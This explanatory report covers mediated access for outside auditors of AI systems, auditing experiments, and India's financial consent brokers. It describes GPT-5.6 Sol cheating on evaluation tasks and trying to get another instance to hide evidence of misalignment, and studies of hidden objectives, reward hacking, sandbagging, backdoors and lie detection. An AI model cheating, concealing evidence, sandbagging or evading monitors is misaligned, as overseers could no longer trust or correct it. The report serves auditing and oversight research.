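# Mediated data access for independent auditors of AI systems

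## What is mediated access, and why would an AI auditor need it?

Mediated access lets people use confidential data without the holder handing it over. An intermediary between the data's holder and its user controls who may see which data, for what purpose and for how long. The intermediary may be an organisation or a technical system that runs under agreed rules. Statistical offices let economists study tax records this way, and in India licensed firms carry bank data between institutions with the customer's permission. AI auditors face a similar problem because they are outside people or bodies that check claims about an AI system, while the developer, the company that built the system, holds much of the evidence.

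Suppose a developer says it did not train its newest model to deceive. An auditor could question the model for weeks without catching it in a lie, either because the model is honest or because it has learned when lying is unsafe. The developer will not release the evidence that could distinguish these cases, which is in the model's internal numbers, saved copies from earlier in its training, and records of what the training rewarded.

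A similar case arose in June 2026, when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR query the model and a "railfree" version of it through an API (an interface for sending requests from one program to another). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, and OpenAI answered a written questionnaire. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had run on the same test software. OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

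METR found this partly reassuring. If OpenAI could catch misbehaviour this overt, it would probably catch worse, especially since it had not trained against the chain of thought. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. But nothing on METR's list of what OpenAI provided would have let METR confirm from training records that OpenAI had avoided it. If monitors catch a later model misbehaving less often, the model may be better behaved or just better at evading them. METR called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking it requires deep access to internal systems.

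According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's earlier replies to an "assurance checklist" had made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading. The checklist's exact wording is not public. Lucas Sato of METR listed it among the redactions and said that none of them affected the conclusions.

### What the developer holds

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes as it processes an input, so they change with each input while the weights stay the same. Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saved at different stages of training. The training data is the material the model learned from. It includes the large general collection used at the start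 and the smaller sets used later for fine-tuning, which is further training towards particular behaviour.

To assess the claim about deception, an auditor could use checkpoints to find the stage at which misleading answers first appeared, and the training data to see whether anyone had supplied examples of them. Activations might reveal an internal signal that accompanies lying, even when the output looks honest.

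Guessing at this material from outside can go wrong. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. After publication, credible sources told the author that the developer had not used the method on that model, so the explanation no longer held. One researcher they interviewed described a difficulty an auditor would recognise, which is that without the training data, it is hard to know whether a model picked up a worrying behaviour directly from the data or generalised to it from something else.

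### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of access an auditor can have, using terms mostly from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. That is enough to try to get the model to lie using handwritten prompts. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. An auditor can then see when a model that answered "no" nearly answered "yes", and can use the probabilities to guide the search for inputs that make the model fail.

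White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights, activations and gradients. The gradients show how small changes to the weights would alter the model's performance. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, retraining it slightly to see whether a dormant harmful ability surfaces. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor can use this material to trace a fault to a dataset or to a decision someone made.

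Outside-the-box access is independent of the other three kinds of access. An auditor may have all of a model's weights but know nothing about its training data, or have the complete data but no model to query. Checking the claim about deception requires both the model and the data.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor may run any analysis on the model, but only indirectly, and cannot copy the weights. In their comparison, this permits every white-box technique they list except copying. If that holds up in practice, an auditor can do the work without possessing the weights, which are what the developer most wants to protect.

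Letting auditors possess the evidence they need is contentious because the same evidence could help someone copy the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. The paper also treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because, it argues, the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee looks weaker now that METR has seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, since a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one.

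### What each side fears

Developers worry most about theft of a model's weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the usual example. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Because Meta had sent out copies, the leak is stronger evidence against distributing models than against giving auditors access to a developer's systems.

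Trade secrets can leak even if an auditor never gets a model's weights. An auditor who learns how a company filters and mixes its training data knows much of how the model was made. Hurel and colleagues, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, rated the risks of each type of access. Reading a model's internals scored high for theft, and seeing its training data scored high for helping someone reconstruct its capabilities. Even ordinary querying scored medium for theft, because a rival can train an imitation on the answers. They call the ratings indicative and concede that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings reflect what informed people worry about, and there is little public evidence of incidents.

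An audit may also need data about people who are on neither side of the deal. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of an audit for discrimination in loan recommendations, which might need personal data about the applicants. Sharing data carries legal risks too. Bucknall and Trager expected considerable legal barriers to sharing information about training data, and some commenters to NTIA wanted creators to be able to request access to datasets to look for their own works. A developer worried about copyright suits could easily take that as a reason not to show the data to anyone.

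Auditors also have secrets to protect, so giving the developer a full view of the audit has a drawback. Tests lose their value if they leak because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to exactly those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Another worry is that the company being audited could interfere with what the auditor publishes. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. The two sides informally understood that the review was for confidentiality, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. This matters even if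 nobody behaved badly, because outside readers cannot tell whether a company will use a future review to block conclusions.

Auditors who work without an invitation fear retaliation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote that companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Some researchers feared lawsuits. They argued that this encourages researchers to study safer and less important problems. Their account comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it shows that the fear exists but provides little evidence of how often companies act on it.

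### Structured access and its critics

Developers had been choosing between releasing their models openly and keeping them secret. The search for a middle option goes back to *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), which proposed "controlled, arm's length interactions" with AI systems. Shevlane argued for treating an AI system as a tool that people can use without possessing it, whereas open release treats it as information to pass around. The controls were meant to stop users from doing harm with the system and from escaping the controls by modifying or reproducing it.

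The main aim was to prevent misuse, and auditing was a side benefit. But Shevlane also suggested an early form of mediated auditing, in which outside researchers could send their analysis tools to the developer, which would run them on the model. Another suggestion was a shared platform for structured access, similar to GitHub, the site where programmers host and exchange code.

To find out how much access researchers need, Bucknall and Trager (2023) classified 66 papers on AI safety by the access each had used, and interviewed 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the authors or their organisation had built the model they studied. Another 22 used openly available models, and only 6 worked through an API alone. None of those 6 studied alignment (making a model behave as its users intend) or interpretability (explaining its inner workings). The sample is skewed towards insiders because the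 search began with the publications of five AI companies and laboratories. But the gap in access between insiders and academics is hard to explain by sampling alone, since only one of the 18 papers by academics used internal access.

The interviews suggest that not every auditor needs maximum access. Researchers who tested models' behaviour said they could still do useful work with basic querying, though they also wanted fine-tuning and expected to need more access as models improved. Interpretability researchers wanted nearly full access. They disagreed about whether an interface could ever meet their needs, and how well mediated access can work depends heavily on the answer. One thought researchers could probe a model's internal structure without seeing the actual numbers, while another thought any such service would reveal much of the architecture.

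Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would offer a model's word probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions, sets of related models and better information about each model. Trusted researchers would get more access than others, but all researchers would get only what their project required.

With a research API, the developer still decides who gets access, which has been an objection to structured access from the beginning. Shevlane addressed it as a concern about centralised power. Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' own researcher programmes invite favouritism towards people with connections or congenial views, and that applicants without connections may get no reply. They proposed that companies delegate the authorisation of accounts to trusted universities or non-profits.

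Bucknall and Trager suggested two remedies. The first was a board to review each application, but they asked only that it be independent of the firm's research activities, so it could still sit inside the firm. The second was a trusted third-party organisation acting as an intermediary between developers and researchers. They warned that such a body might breach competition law, make entry into AI research prohibitively hard, or concentrate even more power in the leading companies. These are serious objections to a badly designed intermediary, but they do little to justify the existing arrangement, in which the company under scrutiny chooses who scrutinises it.

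### Three access levels

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition. It distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it, which people often conflate, and then combines them into three levels.

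| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries to the model, its checkpoints and versions without safety training; chain of thought | Grey-box: adds word probabilities, control of sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | White-box: adds activations, gradients, and fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator writes |
| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Adds deployment settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and safety datasets |
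| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU code, as Charnock and colleagues read it | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

In practice, access fell short of even the first column. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly provide AL2, but for AL3 they found no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They used public information in January 2026, and evaluators began placements inside AI companies the same year.

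They take developers' worries seriously. Word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, an evaluator who serves several companies may carry know-how between them, and supervising a long evaluation takes staff time. They argue that developers can probably contain these risks, as other industries do with similar measures, by using temporary accounts, audit trails, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. The caution is warranted, because developers had not yet tried most of these measures at the deepest level of access.

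Separating the three dimensions is useful because one cannot simply replace another. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has the whole dataset, and a large set of internal reports is of little use to someone with four days to read it. The separation also helps identify the problem in METR's case. METR's model access to GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly that of AL1, but checking the claim that a developer did not train a model to deceive mostly requires the access described in the information row, towards AL3 and arguably beyond it, because a breakdown of the training data is still a developer's summary and would not by itself show what the training rewarded.

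The labels are already used inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues adopted AL1 to AL3 within months, but they put the system prompt and the raw chain of thought at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. Their AL3 also includes the full training data, not just a breakdown of it. A contract that promised "AL2 access" could therefore mean two different things, so any intermediary would do better to list its permissions item by item.

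Even with a perfect list, the intermediary would still have to settle who decides on access and where the analysis runs. The decision could rest with the developer, a board, a university, a regulator, or another body that both sides have agreed to obey. Running the analysis on the developer's machines exposes the auditor's tests to the developer, while running it on the auditor's machines exposes the model's weights to the auditor. If it runs somewhere neither side controls, both have to trust that place.

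## How much does deeper access improve an audit?

By January 2024, the known outside audits of leading closed models had consisted mostly of querying them. Casper and colleagues argued that querying alone could not support a rigorous audit. A model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that only an unusual input sets off. One example is a backdoor, where someone trains the model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Although queries can prove that a fault exists, no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions.

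Casper and colleagues also distrusted the results that querying produces. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. A language model's explanation of a decision often doesn't match how the model reached it. An auditor who sees only the final output also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, which matters if somebody later removes them.

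With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to compute which changes to an input will make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way, although researchers computed them on open models and then transferred them to the closed ones. That weakens the example a little, because the researchers didn't need white-box access to GPT-4 or Claude 2.

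Their best example concerns sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model shifts its answers to suit a user's politics. The auditor can query the model and look for suspicious answers. With access to the model's activations, its internal state, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model probably has no information on which to base the pandering, which is stronger evidence against sycophancy than a long run of answers that show no pandering.

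Casper and colleagues surveyed what each kind of access makes possible, but did not measure how much an audit improves with deeper access. They conceded that methods for reading a model's internals were imperfect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which defended black-box access as the minimum, did not establish when an auditor needs more.

### The hidden-objective game

Researchers can test an audit by planting a fault and seeing whether auditors find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers) and then to conceal that goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal.

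*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams succeeded. The team that failed had only API access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts that team with one that had the model's weights and training data and succeeded.

The result fits Casper's argument, but one failed team is very little evidence. The API team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The comparison also combines access to weights with access to training data, so it can't show which of them mattered. The same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer, and Anthropic says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics.

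Anthropic therefore replayed the game with AI agents, which can start afresh every time. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the goal in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the goal.

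This is better evidence that access to internals and training data helps, but Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, which may have inflated the result. Even with that access, the pooled agents failed more often than they succeeded.

### Trading access against data and compute

In November 2026, Sarah Cen, a co-author of *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, returned to that paper's open question with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho. An auditor's success also depends on how many queries they can make and how much computing power they have. If more queries or computing power could make up for less access, auditors and developers could negotiate how much of each the auditor gets.

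Goyal and colleagues simulate the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they train to answer one audit question from whatever information the auditor may use. They then vary three resources:

- **Access.** A neural network passes its input through a series of hidden layers before it produces an output. At the lowest level the probe receives only the output. The next level adds the model's raw score or, for a language model, a summary of its word probabilities. Further levels add the activations of hidden layers, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input.
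- **Data.** This is the number of queries, with the model's responses, that the auditor can use.
- **Compute.** They measure this by the number of parameters in the probe.

Researchers train probes at every combination of access ℓ, data n and compute p, with 64 runs for each, and test them on cases kept out of training. P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score they can get from those resources. Combinations with the same score form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If the curve runs from high access and little data to low access and much data, more of one can make up for less of the other. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the score.

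The scores are lower bounds, because a better probe might score higher with the same resources. Drawing the curves also requires full access to the models and knowing the right answers, so a real auditor would have to use curves that researchers had already drawn.

**Estimating a fairness gap.** The first task is to measure how differently a model treats two groups. The gap is

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|,

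where f(x) is the model's prediction, A marks the group and E is the average. A lender's model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and had probes estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries.

For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, using more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For the lender with a gap of 0.15, cutting the error by 0.10 could decide whether the estimate is usable, while cutting it by 0.01 would hardly matter. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

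In the second task, the probe has to classify each response as genuine or manipulated. A dishonest developer manipulates a response by receiving a query and returning the model's response to a different input. A lender could do this to make a biased model look fair.

Goyal and colleagues score this task by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks responses, so an auditor still has to choose a threshold for flagging them and accept the resulting false alarms.

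With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute the probe had, since a bare "yes" contains no information about the specific input that produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. These averages include probes that had a single query per model and stayed near chance, so they understate what an auditor with ample data and compute could do. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

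The simulated developer cheated by substituting a nearby input for which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. When Goyal and colleagues tried a cruder swap that ignored confidence, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. A more determined developer might also fake the activations, which would be harder to do but would require a more sophisticated probe to catch.

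All of this assumes that the developer answers the auditor's queries. A trusted intermediary could prevent the swap by running the queries on a model whose identity it had confirmed, without showing the auditor any hidden layers.

**Detecting lies.** The third task uses four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt tells each model either to answer honestly or to deceive, and a user then asks it whether a statement is true. In one lie, Llama 3.3 says that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, is a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The AUROCs below are for the largest probes, averaged over the four models.

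| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Adds word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Adds the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Adds five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor who needs an AUROC of at least 0.90 cannot reach it with the reply text alone, even with 3,000 transcripts. With word probabilities, the auditor needs between 1,800 and 3,000 transcripts. With activations from one hidden layer, 100 transcripts are enough to reach 0.92. A developer that refuses to reveal activations could therefore offer word probabilities and a large set of labelled transcripts instead. This would not be enough for an auditor who needs 0.98, because no amount of data in the experiment made up for the missing activations.

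A probe given word probabilities needed about 1,000 transcripts to match one given only the reply text from 3,000. Compute mattered much less, since a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The first hidden layer brought nearly all the benefit of white-box access, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. This would suit a developer that wants to reveal as little as possible, but results differed widely between models. With smaller probes, the reply text alone gave 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. On Mistral's model, access to deeper layers also continued to improve results, though with enough data the probe did not need hidden layers. A rule that set the level of access by testing one model could be wrong for another.

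The experiment may also understate the value of more data. Each model had fewer than 500 distinct statements, repeated across 6 to 12 transcripts, so the largest samples mostly added new replies to statements already in the probe's data. A more varied collection might have narrowed the gap.

### Lies the detector has not met

The score of 0.99 comes from testing the probe on the same kind of lie it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tried the probes, without retraining, on models that denied knowing something they knew, chose a wrong answer on purpose, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell to 0.67.

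On deliberately wrong multiple-choice answers, the probes' scores for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. For these two models, probes given only text and word probabilities did better than probes also given hidden layers. More training data lowered average performance on new lies at every hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason.

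Access to internals still helped detect some of the new lies. Full access raised the score on false denials of knowledge from 0.41 to 0.68 for Mistral's model and from 0.63 to 0.87 for Qwen. But an auditor checking a new model doesn't know what its lies look like and has no labelled examples of them. For that auditor, 0.67 is a more realistic estimate of performance than 0.99, and nobody should clear a model of deception based on a detector that scores 0.67.

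### Black-box tools often win

Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that black-box methods are more effective than Casper and colleagues judged them to be. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A second, smaller model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the fact. Reading the trained models' internals helped, but the most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and lets the model continue.

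Prefilling uses only text input and output, so it counts as black-box access, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer it. A developer could add it to an auditor's interface without revealing any activations.

In a larger contest, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI agent investigated each model with one of 13 sets of tools and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. With plain chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second model wrote many varied passages of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the passages itself, the gain disappeared, partly because in many runs it never used the tool.

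White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One tool altered the model's activations to try to make it more honest, but success fell to 22.3% because the models produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

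These results depend on the agent's skill as well as the value of access. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may make better use of the same tools. They also gave it no training data to search, although searching training data had helped Anthropic's agents win the hidden-objective game. They planted each behaviour with a narrow round of fine-tuning, which may have made it easier to find than faults that arise by accident across a whole training run.

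The British government's AI Security Institute and its partners studied a different fault, sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In the main game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify those two. Using transcripts, prompting and probes of the activations, the second team classified one of the five models correctly in 160 person-hours. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

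The black-box methods failed to detect the sandbaggers because they imitated a weaker model's answers. The probes did better and correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms on harmless quirks such as double negatives. The auditors then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance. Because there was only one team of auditors, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often any method would succeed.

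Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, and auditors could use this technique immediately. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement is not reliable evidence of sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was hiding the ability. Real sandbagging models might resist the technique better than these models, which researchers had trained to underperform.

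### Which questions justify deep access?

Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to risk. They suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while white-box access may suit a large jump in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the result. Risk is a sensible criterion, but these experiments suggest that the question the audit is meant to answer matters at least as much. For example, a fairness audit of a very powerful model would still gain more from queries than from activations.

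Deep access rarely improves an audit enough to justify it when the question is what a model does on average, such as how often it refuses a request or whether it favours one group. The auditor should instead negotiate for more queries and for assurance that the answers are genuine. The auditor needs either internal signals or an intermediary that runs the model if the developer controls the answers and has a reason to cheat.

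Auditors have good reason to use fine-tuning when they are looking for hidden abilities, and a developer can provide it through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. For hidden behaviour, it makes sense to start with prefilling and free text completion, because they need few resources and have often outperformed the white-box tools. Access to activations is worth adding when auditors have examples of the fault they are looking for, and for some models a single layer may be enough.

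The developer's claim that it did not train its model to deceive is the hardest to check. No detector tested here could confirm it, because a probe that finds no lies may have missed them. The best evidence that training data helps with such a claim comes from the hidden-objective game and Anthropic's rerun of it, but both used the same planted goal. Goyal and colleagues left training data to future work. The argument for showing auditors the training data therefore rests less on measured success than on the fact that the claim is about what happened during training.

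## How do consent brokers in finance work, and how have they performed?

A consent broker obtains, records and enforces a person's permission for one institution to send their data to another. India licenses companies called Account Aggregators to do only this, and 17 were operating in mid-2026.

Before consent brokers existed, lenders had two poor ways to see an applicant's bank statements. The applicant could send PDFs, which take time to check and are easy to forge, or share an online banking password so that software could log in and copy the statements, which is called screen scraping.

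India's central bank issued the current rules (Reserve Bank of India, 2025), which define three roles. A financial information provider holds the customer's data. It is usually a bank, but can also be an insurer, a pension record-keeper or the network that handles sales tax returns. A financial information user wants the data, and must be a firm supervised by an Indian financial regulator. The Account Aggregator carries the customer's permission to the provider and the data to the user.

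### One loan application

Suppose a tailor in Pune asks a finance company for a loan of ₹100,000, about the average size of a loan made through the system. The company wants to see six months of her bank statements, but it has no dealings with her bank.

The lender sends an aggregator a request that describes what data it wants and why. The tailor sees the request in the aggregator's app or on a screen inside the lender's app. The aggregator uses her mobile number to find her accounts, and she chooses which one to share. Her bank confirms that the account is hers, typically by texting her a one-time code. The aggregator is not allowed to ask for her banking password or store it.

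Before she approves, the aggregator has to show her everything the permission will contain and tell her how she can complain. Her approval then becomes a consent artefact, a signed, machine-readable record of what she has allowed. The Reserve Bank prescribes its fields:

| Field | In the tailor's case |
|---|---|
| Identity of the customer, with optional contact details | Her name and mobile number |
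| Nature of the information requested | Six months of statements from one savings account |
| Purpose | Assessing a loan application |
| Identity of the recipients | The finance company |
| An address to notify whenever someone uses the artefact | A web address that receives an automatic message |
| Creation date, expiry date, and the aggregator's identity and signature | Valid for, say, one month |
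| Anything else the Reserve Bank prescribes | |

Legal Wires, an Indian legal publication, adds that an artefact states whether the lender may collect the data once or repeatedly and how long it may keep them.

The lender asks for the statements, and the aggregator presents the artefact to the bank. The bank checks that the permission is valid, that the request's dates and intended use match it, and that the aggregator is genuine. It must then respond in real time. It signs the statements digitally so that any later change can be detected, encrypts them and sends them to the aggregator. The aggregator confirms the lender's identity and delivers the statements. The bank logs the request, and the tailor can look up which permissions she has given and who has received her data.

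The aggregator signs the artefact, and the prescribed fields don't include a customer signature. The bank therefore relies on the aggregator's word that the tailor agreed, which is one reason the aggregator's licence matters.

### Why the aggregator cannot read the statements

The Reserve Bank forbids aggregators from keeping customers' financial data or using it for anything other than passing it on. A dishonest firm could break these rules, but the specifications from ReBIT, the central bank's technology company, add a technical barrier by using Diffie–Hellman key exchange. This method lets two parties agree on a secret key through a messenger who sees every message but cannot work out the key.

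The method starts from a public point G on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which points can be added together. The lender picks a secret number a and sends the point aG with its request. The bank picks its own secret number b and sends back bG. The lender multiplies the bank's point by a, the bank multiplies the lender's point by b, and both arrive at the same point:

a(bG) = b(aG) = abG.

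They derive an encryption key from that point. The aggregator has carried aG and bG, but working backwards from aG to a would take an impractical amount of computing. The bank encrypts the tailor's statements with the key, and only the lender can decrypt them.

This protects the data from an aggregator that only listens. An aggregator that replaced the lender's aG with a point of its own could agree on a key with the bank and read the data, then re-encrypt it for the lender. To prevent this, the bank needs to verify that the point came from the lender. Secrecy therefore depends on how participants manage their digital identities as well as on the encryption.

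Encryption doesn't hide the request itself, either. The aggregator wrote the artefact, so it knows where the tailor banks and that she applied to this finance company on this date. Such records from millions of customers would reveal a lot about who is looking for credit. The Reserve Bank bars aggregators from running any other business, so they have fewer ways to profit from that knowledge.

Customers can withdraw a permission in full or in part. If the tailor stops sharing one account but continues to share another, the aggregator sends the bank a new artefact that reflects her choice, and the bank should then refuse requests under the old terms. But withdrawal does not retrieve statements that the lender already has. The lender is legally bound to use them only as the artefact allows, but nothing in the exchange prevents it from copying a file it has decrypted. A consent broker controls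 whether data leave the holder but has little power over them afterwards, which is a serious limitation for AI audits.

### How India got institutions to take part

A new data-sharing network is of little use to lenders until banks join, and banks gain little from sharing customer data with competitors. India addressed this with licensing, common standards and a requirement that institutions receiving data also share it.

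A company needs a certificate from the Reserve Bank before it can act as an aggregator. It must have at least ₹20 million of its own funds, satisfy the Reserve Bank that its promoters are "fit and proper", and build its platform within 12 months of provisional approval. It may not pass the work to a contractor. An outside auditor has to examine its systems at least once every two years, and the Reserve Bank can send inspectors at any time or cancel the certificate. A bank that connects to an aggregator is therefore dealing with a company that the Reserve Bank has already vetted.

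The rules also take away the provider's discretion. When an aggregator presents a valid artefact, the provider "shall share" the data, even if the lender is a competitor. Only the customer decides whether the purpose is a good one.

Institutions that the Reserve Bank regulates are expected to follow ReBIT's specifications, so a lender can use one format for requests to any participating bank. Without a common format, each pair of institutions would have to agree on its own connection. Sahamati displayed counts of 176 providers and 1,076 users in mid-2026, so connecting them all in pairs could take nearly 190,000 separate arrangements.

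The reciprocity duty, which dates from October 2023, requires an institution regulated by the Reserve Bank that joins as a user to join as a provider too if it holds any of the data the system covers. According to Legal Wires, some institutions had previously joined only as users, and banks were collecting people's insurance and mutual fund records through the system while keeping their own customers' data out of it.

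The duty applies only to institutions that want data from the system, and not to firms overseen only by the insurance, securities or pension regulators. Many lenders also hold none of the specified kinds of data. According to Sahamati figures cited by the finance ministry's Department of Financial Services, 126 institutions both supplied and received data in September 2025, 54 only supplied it and 650 only received it. Since then, the number of institutions receiving data has kept rising, while the number supplying it has barely changed.

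Sahamati, the industry body, began as a not-for-profit alliance that promoted the system and helped its members connect. In June 2026 it also became their self-regulator, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation for the Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2026). The self-regulator's duties include writing codes of conduct, overseeing members and setting up ways to resolve disputes, according to the law firm JSA's *Semi-Annual FinTech Compendium 2025* (2025). The Reserve Bank can revoke the recognition if the body works against its objectives.

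Under this arrangement, Sahamati promotes the system, polices the companies in it and publishes most of the statistics on its performance, which is an awkward combination.

### The record since 2021

The Reserve Bank of India first issued rules for account aggregators in September 2016, and the system launched publicly in September 2021. Customers had linked 39 million accounts by December 2023 and 120 million a year later, according to *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* by CGAP, a financial inclusion research group.

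On the fifth anniversary of the launch, Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026) reported over 500 million fulfilled consents, more than 310 million linked accounts and over 1,100 regulated entities. For the financial year that ended in March 2026, it reported 36.8 million loans that used the system, worth ₹3.82 trillion. Those loans would be 8.4% of India's retail and small-business lending by value and 11.8% by number.

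These are the industry's own figures, and several should be read with caution. The lending total includes every loan for which the lender used the system, but many of those borrowers would presumably have got a loan by sending PDFs instead. The estimates also rest on a partial survey. For the first half of that year, Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Impact Report H1 FY26* uses data from 16 lenders, which accounted for 63.6% of fulfilled consents for lending and reported ₹934 billion of loans. Sahamati scaled this up to ₹1.47 trillion by assuming that the other lenders followed the same pattern, but smaller and less experienced users could easily differ.

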